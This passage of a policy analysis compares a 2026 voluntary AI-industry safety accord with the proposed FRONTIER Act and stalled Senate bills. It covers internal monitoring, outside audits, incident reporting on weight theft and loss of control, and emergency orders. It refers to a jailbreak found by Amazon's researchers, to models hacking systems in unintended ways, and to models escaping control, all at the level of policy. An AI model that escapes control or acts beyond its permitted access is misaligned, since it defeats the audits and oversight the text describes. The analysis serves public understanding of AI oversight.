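- Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should ensure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
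- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that repairs happen.

Large companies use a similar arrangement for their accounts, in which staff, internal auditors, outside auditors and a board committee each check the work of others. The accord lacks two features of financial audits: the law requires them for listed companies, and auditors apply accounting standards that the company did not write. Nobody has yet agreed on equivalent standards for AI safety, but the six companies promised to meet regularly to develop some.

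The accord creates no legal duties. It says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but the companies committed to them anyway. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of Newsweek's coverage. Newsweek's commentary called morality a poor way to regulate such a technology. Vice President JD Vance defended the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

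### The deadlines of 3 December

In early October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to handle AI policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). One of the vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had defended calling Anthropic a supply chain risk.

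The task force met the six companies on 3 December, and the White House published dates for their commitments that evening. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a meeting of the independent board committee.

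The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check are finished. An experienced auditor could help a company write better standards, but would then be partly checking their own work. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet all of its own deadlines before anyone had tested whether its controls work.

A company that misses the dates faces no penalty, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Missing them would be embarrassing, and a company that falsely told customers it had complied might break ordinary laws against deceptive business practices. The government also showed in June that it was willing to restrict a model through export controls. None of these would dependably enforce the accord, because a company cannot tell in advance which failures would have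 consequences.

### What the accord would do about theft, misuse and copying

The accord mainly addresses the summer's incidents. How far it also addresses the older worry that a model might reach the wrong hands depends on how each company interprets it.

| Commitment | Theft of weights | Jailbreak misuse | Copying through outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Only if the company includes security | Probably helps | Only if the company looks for copiers |
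| Internal safety team | Only if the controls cover security | Helps, by finding safeguards that fail | Little effect |
| Outside auditor | Could expose weak defences | Helps, if the auditor tries to break the safeguards | Little effect |
| Board committee | Could insist on more spending | Could delay a release | Little effect |

Mascellino's account of the accord mentions no duty to guard model weights. A company could monitor a model's behaviour closely and still store the weights where a foreign intelligence service could get at them. The omission matters because recent security reviews reportedly put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below RAND's third security level. An outside auditor could check whether a company has moved up a level since, but only if the company asks it to.

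Monitoring and audits are better suited to jailbreak misuse. Monitoring a released model for cyber and biological risks should include watching for customers who get dangerous answers, and an auditor can test safeguards as Amazon's researchers did in June. An audit would probably be more useful before a release than after, but the December dates do not tie it to any release, so a company could launch a new model while the auditor was still examining the previous one.

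The accord would do least to counter copying, because copiers spread their accounts across several providers and one provider's internal controls reveal only part of a campaign. The companies' regular meetings might help more than any of the four layers if the companies use them to agree on how to share information about suspicious accounts, as the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended. The accord would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing the weights of a model like GLM-5.3.

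### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House on 23 July, two months before the accord. The bill covers many of the same issues as the accord. Its five cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who helped draft it, and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. The six sponsors are evenly divided between the parties (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*).

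The bill covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as California's law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office sets out three classes of developer by size, with revenue and AI spending counted over the previous three years. Each larger class has all the duties of the smaller ones, plus others.

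| Class | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly outside audit; register with the government |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Give a government-licensed verifier continuing access |

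A company has to pass both tests to move up a class. A start-up that spent $5 billion on research but sold nothing would stay in the lowest class. It would have to report a theft of its model weights but would not need a safety framework explaining how it protects them. This is a serious gap, because the start-up might use an extremely capable model only for its own research, and thieves would want that model even if the company had no customers.

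For the companies it covers, the bill deals with theft more directly than the accord. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they secure "nonpublic model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfers. The word "nonpublic" removes the doubt that California's "unreleased" leaves about a model like Fable 5. The bill does not specify how strong the protection must be, but officials must write minimum requirements within 180 days of it becoming law.

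Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would count as a "critical safety incident", even if nobody was hurt. The developer would have 72 hours to report it, down from 15 days in an earlier draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. Losing control of a model would also count, which would plausibly include the Hugging Face break-in. The definition would probably not cover the group that used Mythos Preview through a contractor in April, because the group accessed the running model, not its weights. Jailbreaks and large-scale copying would not count by themselves.

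### Who would enforce it

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA decides which models deserve special attention. The FRONTIER Act would give the main role to a civilian official, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the verifiers. The rules would go through public notice and comment, so companies not included in the White House's August briefing could read them and object. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, so the office would not be very independent of the Commerce Department, which ordered restrictions on Fable 5.

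The verifiers would be private organisations that show they are independent of the AI industry. They could examine a very large developer's unredacted records at any time. Unlike auditors under the accord, verifiers would hold a licence, which they would lose if models they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act on their advice. This would give them a reason to report bad news to the companies that pay them.

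The standard they would apply is weaker than it may sound. A developer has to reduce a model's catastrophic risk only until the model's expected benefits outweigh it. For example, if a model will probably bring $30 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster, the average loss is 0.01 × $2 trillion = $20 billion, so by this simple calculation the model passes. The developer and its customers would receive most of the benefits, while the loss could fall on people who never used the model. Estimates of both the benefits and the risk would also be very uncertain, and a developer would have a strong incentive to be optimistic about the benefits.

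Under the federal bill, each violation could cost a company up to $1 million per day, and both the federal government and state attorneys general who choose to take part could sue. A company just large enough for the top class has revenue of about $4.6 million a day, so one continuing violation could cost it roughly a fifth of its revenue. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, however long it lasts, so a company that neglected its framework for a hundred days could owe a hundred times as much under the federal bill.

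### Emergency orders

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

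A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The secretary would have to explain each order and state what would end it. A developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so willfully would be a crime.

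The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came with almost none of these protections. Under the bill's procedure, Anthropic would have received notice and a chance to fix Amazon's jailbreak before the order, unless the danger was too immediate. The shutdown might not have been shorter, since Commerce withdrew its order after 18 days and a provisional order under the bill can last 45. But Anthropic would have known the government's reasons and had a quick way to contest them.

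Amazon's findings probably would not have justified an emergency order. The bill concerns help with cyber weapons that is "not publicly available", and Anthropic found that eight weaker models could produce the same exploit demonstration. Officials could have argued that the technique might unlock more dangerous answers, but they would have needed evidence for that.

The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That wording leaves a large loophole, because a future commerce secretary could still use export law by citing the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain a model, as Secretary Howard Lutnick did in his June letter. If Congress wants the bill to protect developers in cases like Fable's, it will probably have to limit the export power too.

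An emergency order suspending the developer's model would be of little use after a theft, because it would not affect the stolen copy and would take a tool away from defenders. The incident report is more useful because the government can use it to warn likely victims.

### The fight over state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

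The sponsors want a single national standard, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law would help only if it replaced state laws, because differing state laws are costly and confusing. A company that has spent $10 billion on AI should be able to comply with three similar laws, so the argument is stronger for smaller developers, or if many more states pass conflicting laws.

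If Congress replaces working state laws with a federal system, a later administration could neglect that system. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the sponsors' June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July bill is stricter in at least one respect, since it shortened the deadline for reporting incidents. Replacing state law with the federal bill looks favourable on the theft of model weights, because California requires a report only if someone is hurt. But the federal framework duties would begin no sooner than a year after the bill became law, so a sensible compromise would keep the state laws in force until those duties begin.

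### The bill blocked in the Senate

Senator Mark Warner had called in June for mandatory testing before release. On 29 September, the day of the White House ceremony, he sought the Senate's unanimous consent for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Unanimous consent avoids a long debate and a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

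The Senate did not vote on the bill, so it is unclear how many senators would have supported it. Warner promised to keep trying but expected Congress to be away until after the elections on 3 November. He is due to become chairman of the Intelligence Committee, which will make it easier for him to hold hearings on the subject, but a single objection could still block passage by unanimous consent.

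Earlier that month, senators from both parties seemed close to a broader bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that they might introduce it within a week. The draft would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By the day of the accord, the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce anything before the election (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

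Several senators had their own plans. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was preparing one that would require a "kill switch", and Bernie Sanders of Vermont wanted to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of them. In October Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, published six principles for a law, including mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

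The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee. It does not appear to have left either committee by early December. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, so Obernolte and Warner would have to reintroduce theirs.

### Promises or law

The best argument for the accord is speed. If the companies keep to its dates, they will have hired auditors about three months after signing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have at least a year after the bill became law to publish its framework and arrange its first audit. That is a long time, given that open-weight models caught up with Mythos Preview in roughly five to seven months. But the accord's early dates are mainly for hiring people and forming committees, and nobody has promised results by a particular date. The two approaches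 work well together, since auditors who begin now will have some experience by the time Congress acts.

Supporters of voluntary commitments can also argue that legislators will regulate the wrong thing. The FRONTIER Act's threshold, for example, depends on how much computing power went into training, and the under secretary could raise it but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations might be as dangerous as Mythos Preview, and only Congress could then bring it under the law. That is a reason to change this one clause, but the detailed requirements would be in regulations, which officials would have to review every year.

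Competition is a stronger argument for binding law. A company that pays for strong security, which partly benefits outsiders, may fall behind one that does the minimum. A law would put the same burden on all the large American developers, including any that did not sign the accord. American regulators would struggle to supervise Chinese developers, so competitive pressure from them would remain. This is the usual objection to regulating American firms at all. It is weaker against rules for guarding weights than against rules that delay releases, because a stolen American model would help those same Chinese rivals.

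A law could also restrain officials. In June the government made Anthropic withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to delay another, without a published standard in either case. Companies that fear regulation stand to gain from a law that makes officials state their reasons and defend them in court. Some will still worry that a hostile administration would misuse the power to suspend a model, which is reasonable given the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. But the voluntary accord does not protect them from this either, because it leaves every existing government power in place.
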